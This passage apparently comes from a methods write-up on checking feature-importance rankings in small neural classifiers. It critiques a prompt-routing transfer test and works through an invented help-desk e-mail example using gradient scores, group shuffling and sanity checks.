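| Formatting only (8) | 0.000 | 0.561 | 0.860 | 0.249 | 0.101 |

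Nearly all of the improvement is in coding. Business gained seven points, and the other three domains lost a little. A classifier using only the eight formatting features recognised 86% of the new coding prompts, and one using only the other 47 features recognised 99.5%, but one using all the features recognised only 55%. An unfamiliar layout in the new coding prompts therefore can't fully explain the low combined result. The formatting-only classifier may label most heavily formatted prompts as coding, whatever their subject, which would give it high recall and low precision. Or the combined classifier may have learned a narrow combination of layout and grammar that only the original coding collection has. The recall figures are consistent with either explanation.

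The experiment's design also makes it a weak test of the gradient ranking. The ranking came from networks with other feature sets, and the study gives no gradient scores for the set in the transfer test. Removing eight features at once doesn't isolate the effect of whitespace. Because the model was retrained, the experiment compares two different classifiers, as ROAR does. There is also no control that removes eight other features, so part of the gain could come from having fewer features to overfit.

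Even a perfect gradient ranking could not have predicted the result of the transfer test, because whether a strong response to whitespace helps on new prompts depends on how those prompts use whitespace. The test is good evidence that formatting features are risky for routing prompts from new sources, but only indirect evidence that the 63-feature network relies on whitespace most. A direct test would shuffle whitespace and the unresolved label "dep" together in that network's input on held-out prompts, and compare the loss with the loss from shuffling random pairs of features.

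### Checking a grouped ranking step by step

An invented example shows how the tests fit together. A small network sorts e-mails to a help desk into complaints and other messages. The two classes are equally common, and the network labels 90% of 1,000 held-out e-mails correctly, so shuffling can lower accuracy by about 40 points at most. The network's 40 standardised features form four groups. The researcher takes gradients of the difference between the two logits, removes the part that is arbitrary because shares sum to 1, and computes the L2 norm of each group's gradients for each e-mail. The table gives averages over the held-out e-mails.

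| Group | Features | Gradient score | Random group of same size | Ratio | Accuracy lost when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 15 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.14 | 3 points |
| Word classes | 15 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 9 points |
| Layout | 5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 12 points |
| Length | 5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1 point |

Syntax has the highest raw gradient score, but layout ranks first when each group's score is divided by the typical score of random groups of the same size. The researcher first repeats this calculation with ten training seeds, since there is no point in testing an order that changes with every run. Layout has the highest ratio in nine of the ten networks, while syntax and word classes swap places in four.

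Next, the researcher shuffles each group of features as a unit, 20 times. Shuffling layout causes the largest loss, 12 points, which agrees with its ratio. Group size does not explain this loss, since shuffling five random features typically causes a loss of 3 points. Shuffling syntax also causes a loss of only 3 points, despite its steep gradients. With 1,000 e-mails, sampling error can shift these losses by a point or two, so the result for length is compatible with zero.

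The low figure for syntax could mean that the network hardly relies on it or that another group can replace it. Shuffling groups in pairs distinguishes these possibilities. The network loses 27 points when syntax and word classes are shuffled together, far more than the 12-point sum of their separate losses, so each group can largely replace the other. Shuffling layout and length together causes a 13-point loss, which equals the sum of their separate losses, and length adds equally little when paired with the other groups. These results support the claim that this network relies most on grammar, as measured by both syntax and word classes, and next on layout, better than the claim that syntax matters most.

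A fault in the scoring could have produced the low score for length, so the researcher tests the method by adding artificial rows to the training table. In each one, average sentence length is either four standard deviations above normal or four below, chosen at random, and this value alone determines the label. A network trained on the enlarged table labels 99% of new artificial rows correctly, while the original network performs at chance. On these rows, the ratio for length rises to 2.3 and the group ranks first. The scoring method can therefore detect reliance on length. Because the check uses a different network, it adds no evidence about the original classifier.

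On e-mails from another company, the original network's accuracy is 70%, and shuffling layout raises it to 75%. Unlike the prompt study's experiment, this test involves no retraining, so the gain shows that the network's own response to layout is misleading on these e-mails. In another test, the researcher removes the blank lines and bullet marks from 200 real e-mails, recomputes all 40 features and reruns the network. The label changes in 34 e-mails, compared with 3 after a control edit that only replaces names. Every feature now comes from a readable text, so these changes can't be explained as reactions to an impossible input.
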